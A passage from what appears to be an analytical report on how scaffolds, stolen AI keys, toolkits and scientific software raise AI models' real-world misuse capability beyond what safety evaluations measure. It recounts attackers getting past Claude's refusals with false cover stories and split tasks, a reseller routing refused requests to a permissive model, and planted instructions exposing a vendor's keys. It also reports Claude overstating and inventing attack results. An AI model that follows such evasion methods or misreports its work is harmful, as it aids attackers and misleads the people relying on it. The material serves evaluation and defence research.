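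But Anthropic also wrote that clearly ruling out the next threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible under the current regime". It had a limited understanding of the people who might attempt such an attack, partly because of restrictions on access to information, and could not say with confidence how a model's abilities would translate into real risk. So it did not know enough about B to compare it with A. Hacking posed a different problem, because there was no longer a failed test to argue from. Opus 4.6 had come close to the maximum score on one of the company's main tests, and Anthropic said its existing cyber tests could no longer track progress.

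Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the framework that contains its thresholds, reports that the company found its preset capability levels much more ambiguous than it expected, and that the science of evaluation could not yet give "dispositive answers". Where Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards as if the model had.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could not help create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again decided, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare experts such weapons require.

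An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agreed with the conclusion about Mythos 5.1 but questioned one of the tests behind it. In an RNA sequence design task, human participants could spend two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that a comparable scientist is paid $150 to $250 an hour and that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. They asked Anthropic to show how the score changed with a larger budget. A well-resourced team, the kind of attacker that the threshold concerns, would almost certainly spend more than $50.

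### Named attackers and an expiry date

One response to these difficulties is to stop arguing that the model is safe because it is incapable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) revises the DeepMind safety case and lists scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context as a serious, unresolved objection to the claim that the model lacks stealth capabilities. It recommends dropping that branch of the argument and relying on controls that would work even if the model had those capabilities.

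Defenders of inability arguments can reply that the problem is the phrase "every relevant attacker", which a developer can replace with a narrower claim. For example, the developer might claim that until June 2027, a technical non-expert with $1,000 and several weeks, using the model through the company's monitored service, will not match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding flaws in critical infrastructure. It could add that the claim lapses early if anyone publishes a scaffold that raises the model's score above a stated threshold. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend both limits, saying that a safety case should state how long it is valid and describe what behaviour would make it invalid.

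The second premise is much easier to defend for a claim of this kind. An attacker with $1,000 mostly uses free or commercial software, which evaluators can get too. Evaluators can also use an unrestricted model and have more money and skill than the attacker. Even Barnett and Thiergart, who reject evaluations as proof of what a model can never do, accept that testing can in principle settle questions of misuse, because evaluators only have to find what human attackers could get the model to do.

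Even a claim about amateurs needs the expiry date, because their resources depend on what other people release. An intrusion company may spend $5 million on a scaffold that later leaks, and then the analyst with $1,000 has it too. Evaluators can watch for leaks and repeat the test. While the scaffold stays secret, the danger comes from the company that built it. A claim about amateurs does not cover such attackers, so the developer needs a separate argument for them, probably based on safeguards and the security of the model's files.

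The reply works best for a model that the developer hosts and can still restrict when the claim expires. The developer of an open-weight model has to estimate before release what amateurs will be able to add to it over the following years.

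## What documented attackers have supplied to AI models

A developer needs some idea of what resources attackers have before it can claim that its testers had equally good ones. The most detailed public evidence comes from investigations of real misuse, often by the company whose model the attackers used. Investigators can usually establish which resources an attacker assembled, but rarely how often those resources led to success.

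### A state campaign with ordinary tools

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful succeeded.

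Any tester could get most of the attackers' tools. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the group ran Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets its model write and run programs, on a Kali Linux machine. AISI's range tests in July 2026 reportedly used Kali too. The group's network scanners and password crackers were overwhelmingly open-source. Its own contribution was the automation software that connected Claude to these tools, divided each attack among several copies of the model, and recorded progress so that work could resume days later.

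People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. This review probably mattered more than its length suggests, because Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and occasionally invented them. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as discoveries.

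The group also needed a cover story, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were running defensive tests, and they gave it tasks that each looked harmless alone. The deception worked long enough to start the campaign. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

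Anthropic's own tests from about the same time were more reassuring. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, reported that the model still failed the hardest challenges. Feedback from Anthropic's red team suggested that the model could not conduct advanced or mostly autonomous cyber operations. Anthropic did not name the version of Claude that GTG-1002 used, but it detected the campaign before Sonnet 4.5 came out, so the attackers presumably had an older model.

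The test result and the campaign are compatible. GTG-1002's methods were mostly not advanced, and a person stepped in wherever a mistake would have had serious consequences. The group could also try 30 organisations and benefit from any it breached, whereas a model on a cyber range faces one network. If "a handful" means four, the success rate was about 13% per target. That rate would make a model look unreliable on a range, but an intelligence service might be very pleased with four such victims.

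A developer who read the system card as evidence that Claude was of little use to state hackers would therefore have been wrong, even if the red team described the model accurately. The affordance gap was probably positive. The toolkit can't explain much of it, since testers have the same one, so the automation and the human reviewers are likelier explanations. The size of the gap is unknown because nobody ran Claude against the same 30 organisations without the automation and reviewers.

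### What attackers added in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models. Five of the hacking cases show how varied the attackers and their resources were.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes it | What the attacker supplied | What the model did | Limits and failures |
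|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russian spies whose methods match the group known as Midnight Blizzard | Custom malware, a phishing platform, disposable servers | Ran much of the operation, from setting up servers to sorting stolen data | Security products caught some of the malware, which the agents then rebuilt |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters criminal collective | Stolen passwords and access keys, rented servers, victims' AI accounts | Nearly all the work in a theft of data belonging to about 200 organisations | One operator left servers and access tokens exposed |
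| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates | Copies of security products to practise on, shared tools, lasting campaign records | Searched for unknown flaws around the clock | Operators still did hands-on work during intrusions |
| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | AI keys stolen from a vendor, open-source attack software | Tested websites for weaknesses without supervision | Never obtained the unreleased Claude model it wanted |
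| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone | Stolen AI keys, a custom scanner, leaked personal data | Scouted targets, reviewed code, helped develop an exploit | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |

GTG-1002 had to build its automation in 2025. By 2026 anyone could download software that did much of the same work, and Anthropic found both GTG-50020 and the lone hacktivist using public frameworks of this kind. If an evaluator had concluded in late 2025 that only a state could supply such a scaffold, that conclusion would have been out of date within months.

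Some attackers also gave the model feedback on whether its work succeeded. GTG-10007 had the model write attack code, try it on copies of the target product and revise it until it worked. In one month, one such effort yielded more than a dozen possible flaws that were previously unknown. GTG-20006 had agents watch for signs that security products had recognised its malware. A model attacking "The Last Ones" gets no feedback about the alarms it trips.

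The attackers' computing budgets are harder to compare with a test's because several of them were spending someone else's money. The hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month. These keys are the credentials that let a program use a paid AI service. Affiliates of ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key also makes the thief's activity look like the owner's. But the owner can cancel the key, so an attacker needs a steady supply, and criminals now steal and sell keys for this purpose.

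### Rockets, drones and laboratories

In the weapons cases, the attackers brought hardware and expertise, and the model mostly wrote software. Anthropic describes a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of human engineers to develop guidance software for a rocket. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a role, such as writing code or reviewing another copy's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over separate sessions.

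The cell then test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours it asked Claude why. A failed launch provides useful information of a kind that no written question set can supply. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that it could run without Claude. A group of freelancers in Russia who were developing attack drones likewise tested their code on real circuit boards, and they rented processors to train a vision system.

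Anthropic's biology cases involve working scientists, and the company does not assert that any of them meant harm. All used Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service, through resellers or servers that hid their location. One reseller's platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, with links to civilian and military institutions. The platform's developer added a fallback that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Evaluators generally test one model at a time, so they may treat a refusal as final even though a platform like this would send the request to another model.

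Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. Anthropic's filters confined this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical. But the researcher had professional training and probably access to virus samples. Trials with untrained volunteers are poor evidence about such a person, who already has most of what a biological threat model requires. A stronger AI model might help this person in quite different ways than it would help the volunteers.

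### The victim's own AI at Binance

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied involvement. *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026) and *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarise the company's account of how the theft happened.

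In June an engineer on Binance's cryptocurrency wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer's job was and who their colleagues were. In September they approached a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive of a fake company, this engineer downloaded an infected coding test. On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. The theft began nine days later and lasted nearly four hours.

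Neither AsiaOne nor Constantin explains what the AI tool did or how much it did alone, so the theft is weak evidence about any model's abilities. It matters for testing because a company's internal AI tool may have permission to reach systems that an outsider can't, and instructions given through it may look like ordinary work. The cyber ranges described earlier contain no such tool for a model to capture.

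Such a tool is part of the target until the attacker captures it, so giving it to the model at the start of a run would misrepresent the attack. An evaluator would have to build a range in which the fictional company has its own AI assistant, with realistic permissions, and see whether the model finds and misuses it. The GTG-50020 case suggests a variant of this test, in which the attacker plants instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system. In that case, the planted instructions caused the system to expose the keys it held. The attacker then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days.

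### How much attackers need AI

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the victim's AI was the only new element in the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other steps, such as the fake recruiter and the reused passwords, and concludes that "none of it required a model." The attackers may still have used one for those steps.

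Adrian Sanabria, who writes a newsletter on cyber defence, similarly argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that most ordinary criminals want easy money, not a test of their skills. Flaws that are years old still give them plenty of opportunities, and Sanabria has seen no rise in attacks through previously unknown ones. Real attacks are also much simpler than most capture-the-flag puzzles. If so, whether a model can solve an expert puzzle makes little difference to the danger that a company with unpatched software already faces.

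None of the hacking operations in Anthropic's 2026 report depended on an entirely novel technique, and a human directed every step of several of the most serious ones. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 69% used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network. Cyber ranges therefore test a use of AI that was rare even among these accounts.

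It may not stay rare. The share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move through networks also had above-average risk scores.

Sceptics are most convincing when they doubt that attackers need new methods, and less convincing about labour. An old flaw is only useful to a criminal who finds a vulnerable machine, works out how it is set up and locates something worth stealing. Anthropic argues that this work takes so little effort with AI models that one person can pursue dozens of victims, including some who were previously not worth the trouble. Sanabria suspects that even a five-figure bill might put criminals off using AI for a whole attack, at least until open-weight models can carry one out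 reliably. Stolen keys weaken that argument, since the thief doesn't pay the bill. Sanabria also expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can handle a whole attack.

Anthropic's claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" goes further than its cases support. The two students in GTG-10007 were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. The weapons developers already had relevant expertise. The hacktivist is a better example, but Anthropic doesn't know what that person could have done without AI. Unlike the RAND study, these cases have no comparison group, so Anthropic relies on its own judgement of how many skilled people such a campaign would once have needed.

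### Who gets into a case report

All the Anthropic cases involve people the company caught, and it says the cases it chose for its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". Guru and colleagues also selected their 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts, keeping those with enough detail to classify. Both selections favour attackers who did a lot and did it visibly.

Differences in detection can make careful attackers look rarer than they are. Suppose 100 careless attackers and 20 careful ones use a model, and the developer catches 80% of the careless and 10% of the careful. The developer will then know of 80 careless attackers and two careful ones, so careful attackers will make up 2% of the known cases but 17% of the real total. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no trace in a developer's records. Case studies also rarely include people who asked for help,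 got nowhere and gave up, so the published cases can't provide the success rate that the formula for the affordance gap requires.

Developers can also benefit from reporting foiled attacks, because these reports can make their models look powerful and their safeguards look effective. Anthropic links the absence of malicious hacking with Fable and Mythos to the models' safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic would also have found nothing if it had failed to detect such attackers, and it has limited who can use Mythos. A few developer accounts have some outside confirmation. Microsoft, for example, published its own report in July 2026 on GTG-20006's thefts from hotel guests.

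Victims' accounts, especially early ones, have different problems. On 30 October, Binance's *Security Incident Update* suggested that the thieves had got in through one engineer's laptop. Four days later, the company described intrusions involving three engineers.

A well-documented case is good evidence that at least one attacker had a resource, so a test meant to represent such attackers should include it. If a resource doesn't appear in the public record, that is much weaker evidence that attackers lack it. Segal calls Binance the first large incident in which the misuse of a victim's own AI tools has come up publicly. An evaluator who designed a range in early 2026 by copying known attacks would probably have left those tools out.

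## Security software and attack toolkits

Evaluators can measure the effect of software like GTG-1002's automation more easily than the effect of most other things attackers supply, because they can run the same model against the same simulated network with and without the software.

### Why software multiplies a model's ability

An attack on a network is a long chain of steps, most of which depend on the ones before. If a model gets each step right with probability q, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing a chain of n steps is:

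chance of completing the chain = q^n

A model that gets 90% of steps right completes a 20-step attack only 12% of the time. At 99%, it would succeed 82% of the time.

Software can reduce the number of steps in an attack. To find the machines on a network, a model with only a shell has to choose a scanner, write the command correctly and interpret pages of output. A toolkit can replace these steps with a single "scan" action that runs a program already written and debugged. If five such actions replace the 20 steps, and each works 98% of the time, the attack succeeds in about 90% of runs.

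Software can also check whether each step worked and give the model one more try if it didn't. A step that fails 10% of the time would then fail twice in a row only 1% of the time, so this alone would raise the success rate of the 20-step attack from 12% to 82%. The real benefit is usually smaller, because a model that has misunderstood something tends to make the same mistake again.

Long attacks also make it harder for a language model to keep track of what it has found. The model works from its context, the text it has read and written so far. After a hundred commands, that context may contain a password from one machine among thousands of lines about other machines. A toolkit can store the password in a database and retrieve it when the model needs it.

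Google's Project Naptime (2024), an early demonstration, gave models a code browser, a debugger, a Python interpreter and an automatic check of whether an attack had worked. This scaffold produced GPT-4 Turbo's large improvement in Barnett and Thiergart's example.

### The Incalmo experiment

Naptime dealt with flaws in single programs. The most thorough comparison for attacks on whole networks is *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. The researchers built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. They generated 30 layouts by algorithm and based the other ten on real breaches and earlier research. One network imitates the 2017 theft from the credit agency Equifax, in which attackers broke in through web servers with a known, unpatched flaw and used passwords found there to reach 48 databases.

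Claude Sonnet 4 attacked every network in two set-ups. In the first, it had a shell and a prompt that the researchers had written with a security expert at a leading AI company. In the second, it had the researchers' toolkit, Incalmo. The first set-up was the best of several existing systems that the researchers had tried on ten of the networks. Sonnet 4 had five attempts at each network, each lasting up to 75 minutes, to reach "critical assets", meaning important data or control of important machines.

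| Result across 40 networks | Shell and expert prompt | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one critical asset | 3 | 37 |
| Succeeded in all five attempts | 0 | 28 |
| Reached at least half of the assets | 0 | 21 |
| Reached every asset | 0 | 9 |

The first row counts a network as a success if any of the five attempts worked, but the table also allows a rough estimate of the success rate per attempt. With Incalmo, all five attempts succeeded on 28 networks and at least one succeeded on another nine, so at least 149 of 200 attempts succeeded, or about 75%. With the shell, three networks had at most four successes each, so at most 12 of 200 attempts succeeded, or 6%. The affordance gap on these networks between an attacker who has Incalmo and a tester who has only the shell is therefore at least 68 percentage points. The attacker would also need little time or money, since a successful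 attack took under an hour and cost at most $15 in model fees.

Singer and colleagues studied the logs to find out why models did so badly with a shell. Depending on the model and the network, 47% to 90% of what they tried was irrelevant to the attack, such as guessing passwords for services that did not accept them. They also carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant tasks incorrectly. Failed break-ins were especially damaging because the model then missed everything it would have discovered once inside. In the few cases where Sonnet 4 got into a machine, it often repeated the break-in for every new command instead of setting up a lasting connection. Its context also filled with useless output, including more than 30,000 characters of file names from a single command in one run.

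Incalmo leaves the planning to the model and most of the execution to ordinary programs. The model can request five tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information, and copying data out. A program then selects the commands. If a task requires an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, the program searches a library for one. Other programs record information found during the attack, work out possible routes through the network, and maintain connections to captured machines.

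The researchers then tested ten models on ten of the networks with parts of the toolkit removed. Without access to the stored records and the possible routes, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Without the five large tasks, no model succeeded on any network, although each could still call 19 smaller ready-made actions, including specific exploits. Having a working exploit was evidently not enough, because the models could not reliably assemble small actions into an attack.

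In another experiment, researchers replaced the programs behind the five tasks with copies of Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system failed on all three networks when they replaced all five programs, but succeeded on all three when they replaced only the program for moving between machines. The chain formula predicts something similar, since an attack is more likely to succeed with one unreliable step than with five. However, each copy of Sonnet had only ten interactions to finish its task, and might have done better with more.

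### How much of the success belongs to the model

The choice of model made little difference with Incalmo. All ten models succeeded on six to nine of the ten networks. Small models using Incalmo together succeeded on nine networks, while larger models using the shell together succeeded on only two. On the Equifax network, the small Claude Haiku 3.5 copied every database using Incalmo, whereas Sonnet 4 got one file using the shell. Singer and colleagues concluded that how the toolkit divided up the work mattered more than model size.

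Models needed a minimum level of skill to benefit much from the toolkit. The open-weight models tested produced no meaningful results, and some could not follow instructions or write shell commands correctly.

Incalmo's programmers deserve some of the credit for the 37 networks. Singer and colleagues also tested Caldera, an automated attack tool with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, and it made very little progress. So a large stock of tools was not enough without a good planner. A closer test of Claude's contribution would keep Incalmo but replace Claude with a simple script that tried each possible route in turn. If the script did nearly as well, most of an attacker's gain would come from the toolkit, and the uplift from AI would be much smaller even though the affordance gap was the same.

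The networks also suited the toolkit. Describing an earlier version of the study in June 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that anyone threatening real networks would have to add new ones. The attacks relied on known flaws, and nobody was defending the networks. The 68-point gap therefore applies to an attacker whose tools fit the target. Someone who used Incalmo against a bank running software the tools weren't built for would probably gain much less.

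But a capable group could adapt the framework, since the code is public and only about 8,000 lines of Python. Some of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 cases built more than that themselves. The poor fit is a serious obstacle for an amateur with a weekend, but probably not for an intelligence service with several months.

### Later models with standard tools

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped using Incalmo in its own tests. It instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a shell on a Kali Linux machine, explaining in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* that models had improved enough to do without the toolkit. On nine of the simulated networks, at least one Claude model reached a critical asset in four, but none did in the other five. Anthropic took these five failures as evidence of a "critical gap" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to run attacks by itself, and concluded that this gap significantly reduced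 the risk of catastrophic harm.

That conclusion does not follow for misuse. An attacker has no reason to give up the toolkit, so a test without it is a poor measure of what an attacker could do with the model. With Incalmo, an older and weaker model had already reached critical assets on most of Singer and colleagues' networks. Testing the newer model without Incalmo was still a reasonable way to measure its general ability, because a model that succeeds with a plain shell can probably also attack networks for which nobody has built a toolkit.

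In early 2026, Anthropic announced that Sonnet 4.5 could steal all the simulated personal data in the Equifax network using only standard, open-source tools. Security expert Bruce Schneier, who quotes the announcement in *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), thought that models were improving at this faster than expected.

Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.5 step by step. With only a shell, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded that its environment was too restricted and gave up without scanning the target. With the Incalmo toolkit, it took the data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 needed only the shell. It recognised the outdated software on the web server, recalled the flaw and wrote a working exploit. Incalmo had supplied this knowledge to Sonnet 3.5, so part of what had been an affordance was now a capability of the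 newer model.

Sonnet 4.5 managed this in two of five trials, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The flaw was also famous, and people had been writing about it since 2017. On five of the nine networks, the model still made no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

The comparison did not include Sonnet 4.5 with Incalmo, so it can't show how far the gap had narrowed. The toolkit could raise the model's success rate by at most 60 percentage points on the Equifax network, where the model already succeeded in 40% of trials, and by up to 100 points on the five networks where it never succeeded.

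Claude Opus 4.6 went further with standard tools. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran it on eight networks of 2 to 30 machines, built with the same software as Singer and colleagues' networks. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products or training ranges. They used CAI, a general open-source scaffold. Singer and colleagues had paired an earlier version of CAI with Sonnet 4, and it reached no critical assets. Given an hour per network, Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (41%), including every flag on the four smaller networks. On one 30-machine network, it took over the web servers and the employees' computers but never found a route to the databases. The two studies used different networks and scoring, so their results are only roughly comparable, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues did not test Opus 4.6 with Incalmo.

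The researchers compared simpler and more elaborate scaffolds on a commercial practice network with 27 flags. A single copy of Opus 4.6 captured 14 flags, as did several copies working separately. A team of copies that could communicate reached 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. The previous model, Opus 4.5, captured eight at best, although technical failures cut short most of its runs. In this case, upgrading the model seems to have helped more than changing how its copies were organised. However, all the set-ups used the same hacking tools, so the experiment can't show whether specialised tools would have helped.

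### Booz Allen's models and harnesses

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) makes a much bolder claim for software. The American consulting firm has a commercial interest in the subject. In September 2026 it announced the report in the same press release as Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attackers.

The report's Cyber Weapon Index averages two scores out of 100. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled software, and the other measures how far it gets in breaking into a defended corporate network. Booz Allen tested 18 models without a tool menu or scaffold, so that the scores would reflect the models alone. Claude Mythos came first with 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. But "Claude Sonnet" reportedly "rivaled" Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack harness, or scaffold.

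The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* inferred from this that the harness had closed a gap of 67 points. Booz Allen's report doesn't give a score for Sonnet with the harness or the number of runs, and it doesn't describe the harness. It also doesn't make clear whether Sonnet rivalled Mythos on both halves of the index. Without the harness, Sonnet 5 scored 27 on the break-in and zero on finding flaws, while Mythos scored 86 and 74. The claim is easier to believe for the break-in than for the whole index, because software that keeps a model on course through a network would not necessarily help it find a subtle error in machine code.

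If Sonnet refused some steps when it worked alone, some of its improvement with the harness may have come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. Booz Allen found that a model may refuse an attack in one setting but carry it out when given specialised tools or a different description of the job. An attacker would benefit from either change, but an evaluator would need to know whether refusals or skill had changed, because weak refusals and strong tools need different remedies.

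The index has since come to support the opposite view. On 28 October 2026 Booz Allen extended it to 30 models, still without scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 took full control of the test network in every attempt, whether or not it started with a stolen password. A toolkit could not have improved that result, though it might have made the attack faster or cheaper. China's GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, scored 70 for the break-in, up from a best Chinese score of 47 in September. The open-weight models in Singer and colleagues' study were too weak to use a toolkit, but this one can evidently make substantial progress without one.

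### Whether better models still need custom tools

These results fit the view that better models make custom tools unnecessary. Knowledge that Incalmo had to supply in early 2025 was in the model itself by the end of the year, and by late 2026 a model with no scaffold could take over a whole defended test network.

General-purpose software now also does some of the work of specialised toolkits. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a set of security puzzles that people found hard even with eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. According to RAND, someone with no security expertise can now solve all of them in under an hour, provided they can install Claude Code. The models had probably improved too, which would explain part of the change. But Claude Code is an ordinary programming tool that can already run commands, keep files and test its own work.

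The opposing view is that better models find new uses for tools. Incalmo's remaining failures support this, because they came mostly from poor planning. On the three networks where it never succeeded, the model had to scan again from inside after breaking in, but it seemed not to understand that scanning from a different place could give a different result. In other runs, the model took one asset and stopped, although it could have used the toolkit to find routes to more. A better planner with the same toolkit would probably have reached more of the assets. But real attackers kept investing in software as models improved, and skill at writing exploits does not replace the feedback that GTG-10007's model got from its practice targets.

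The two views are compatible if they apply to tasks of different lengths. Suppose, using invented figures, that an older model gets 90% of steps right, a newer one gets 99% right, and a toolkit removes 90% of each model's errors. The chain formula then gives the results.

| | 20-step attack | 200-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Older model alone | 12% | Almost 0% |
| Older model with toolkit | 82% | 13% |
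| Newer model alone | 82% | 13% |
| Newer model with toolkit | 98% | 82% |

For the older model, the toolkit adds 70 points on the short attack and 13 on the long one. For the newer model, it adds 16 points on the short attack and nearly 70 on the long one, so the gap has moved to harder tasks. An evaluator who looked only at the short attack might reasonably decide that the toolkit was no longer worth including.

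A sufficiently capable model might also write its own toolkit during the attack. It would then mainly need more time and tokens, so leaving out a ready-made toolkit would make little difference in a test with a generous budget. Sonnet 4.5 was evidently not that capable on the five networks where it made no progress.

In this example, leaving out the toolkit hides the most capability when a task is just beyond what the model can do alone. The five networks where Sonnet 4.5 failed were probably tasks of this kind, since the older Sonnet 4 could already attack most of the study's networks with Incalmo. Anthropic therefore had the most reason to retest those five with the toolkit before treating failure as a sign of safety.

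## Scientific software in biology and chemistry

Security toolkits mostly automate work that a model could in principle do by typing commands, which is why Claude Sonnet 4.5 could eventually manage without the Incalmo toolkit on the simulated Equifax network. Much scientific software is harder to replace, because it computes answers that nobody has written down.

A general language model learns mainly from text, while a specialised biological model learns from measurements such as protein structures or DNA sequences. *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the order of its building blocks. It can do this accurately for a protein that nobody has studied, whereas a language model would need AlphaFold or a similar tool. Genome models learn which DNA sequences are plausible and can write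 new ones. In chemistry, synthesis planners suggest ways to make a molecule, and other programs control laboratory robots that measure and mix liquids.

To use any of this software, someone has to choose the right program, install it, prepare the data and decide whether to trust the result. A language model working as an agent can now do much of that, so a biologist who can't program can ask for an analysis in plain English.

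A test made up only of written questions misses what this combination can do, and how much it misses depends on the questions. Cai, Kleist and colleagues describe BioReason, a system that feeds a DNA model's representation of a sequence into a language model. When the questions described a gene in words and asked which disease a variant of it causes, the language model alone was right 90% of the time, and adding the DNA model made little difference. When the task was to judge from the DNA sequence whether a variant was harmful, the language model alone was right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing. Adding the DNA model Evo 2 raised this to 80%.

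### Chemistry with and without tools

Two systems from 2023 made scientific agents well known. *ChemCrow* describes a language model with 18 tools, including literature search, software for predicting reactions and a link to a robotic synthesis platform. Coscientist could run experiments in a cloud lab, an automated laboratory that customers control over the internet. Both were small-scale demonstrations, with 14 tasks for ChemCrow and six for Coscientist.

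Yu, Baker and colleagues (2024) made a larger comparison in *ChemToolAgent*, testing GPT-4o alone, with ChemCrow's tools, and with an improved set of 29 tools.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | With ChemCrow's tools | With 29 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a molecule from its structure | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12% | 72% | 78% |
| Propose starting materials for a molecule | 0% | 8% | 42% |
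| Answer school and college exam questions | 80.5% | 43.3% | 71.0% |
| Answer graduate exam questions | 40.5% | 27.5% | 33.8% |

Tools made GPT-4o much better at specialised tasks but worse at exams, so an evaluator who used only exam questions might have concluded that chemistry tools were useless to an attacker. The quality of the tools also mattered. On the third task, ChemCrow's tools added 8 percentage points and the improved set added 42, so it isn't enough for a developer to report that a model "had chemistry tools".

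The mistakes also had different causes. On the specialised tasks, more than 99% of the improved system's errors came from its tools, usually because a prediction program was wrong. A better language model would have helped little there without better software. On the school and college questions, more than 90% of the errors were faulty reasoning. Yu and colleagues think the extra work of handling tools may have made these errors more likely.

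### Agents and experts on the same tasks

Two benchmarks from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio compare agents with human specialists. *ABC-Bench*, by Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), gave eight models a command line, programming tools and biology software. The human experts had doctorates or equivalent experience, and they could spend up to five hours on each task. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, by Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026), tested 15 models on the steps of redesigning a viral protein. The models had to run one program that proposes protein sequences and interpret the output of another that predicts their structures. Eleven experts attempted three of the steps, with one to four hours per step.

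The table gives average scores out of 1, with partial credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro took ABC-Bench and the earlier Gemini 3 Pro took ABLE.

| Task | Experts | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench: design DNA pieces that join into a given sequence | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| ABC-Bench: disguise a DNA order from suppliers' safety screening | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| ABC-Bench: program a laboratory robot | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| ABLE: plan the whole design process | 0.55 | 0.88 |
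| ABLE: generate sequences with the design program | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| ABLE: pick the best candidates from structure predictions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The experts scored low on ABC-Bench partly because they had to write code for jobs that they would normally do by hand or with a dedicated design program. Several lost marks through programming errors. In effect, the human baseline also had an affordance gap. On ABLE, experts who had used such tools before averaged 0.94 at running the design program, while the others averaged 0.72.

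As with long cyberattacks, high scores on single steps don't mean a model can reliably complete the whole task. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of ABLE's eight practical steps. Multiplying its rates of perfect scores, as Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues suggest, gives a 2.7% chance of completing all eight in a row. Its weakest steps were identifying the parts of the protein to preserve and working out a design strategy, each with a 30% success rate. If an attacker knew enough biology to do those two steps, the same calculation gives the model a 30% chance of completing the other six.

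Some of the weaker models had an easily fixed problem. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, often stopped before calling any tools, and it averaged 0.29 at running the design program. When it kept going, it averaged 0.97, above the experts. An evaluator who counts the abandoned runs as failures may badly underestimate what the model could do for someone who tells it to continue.

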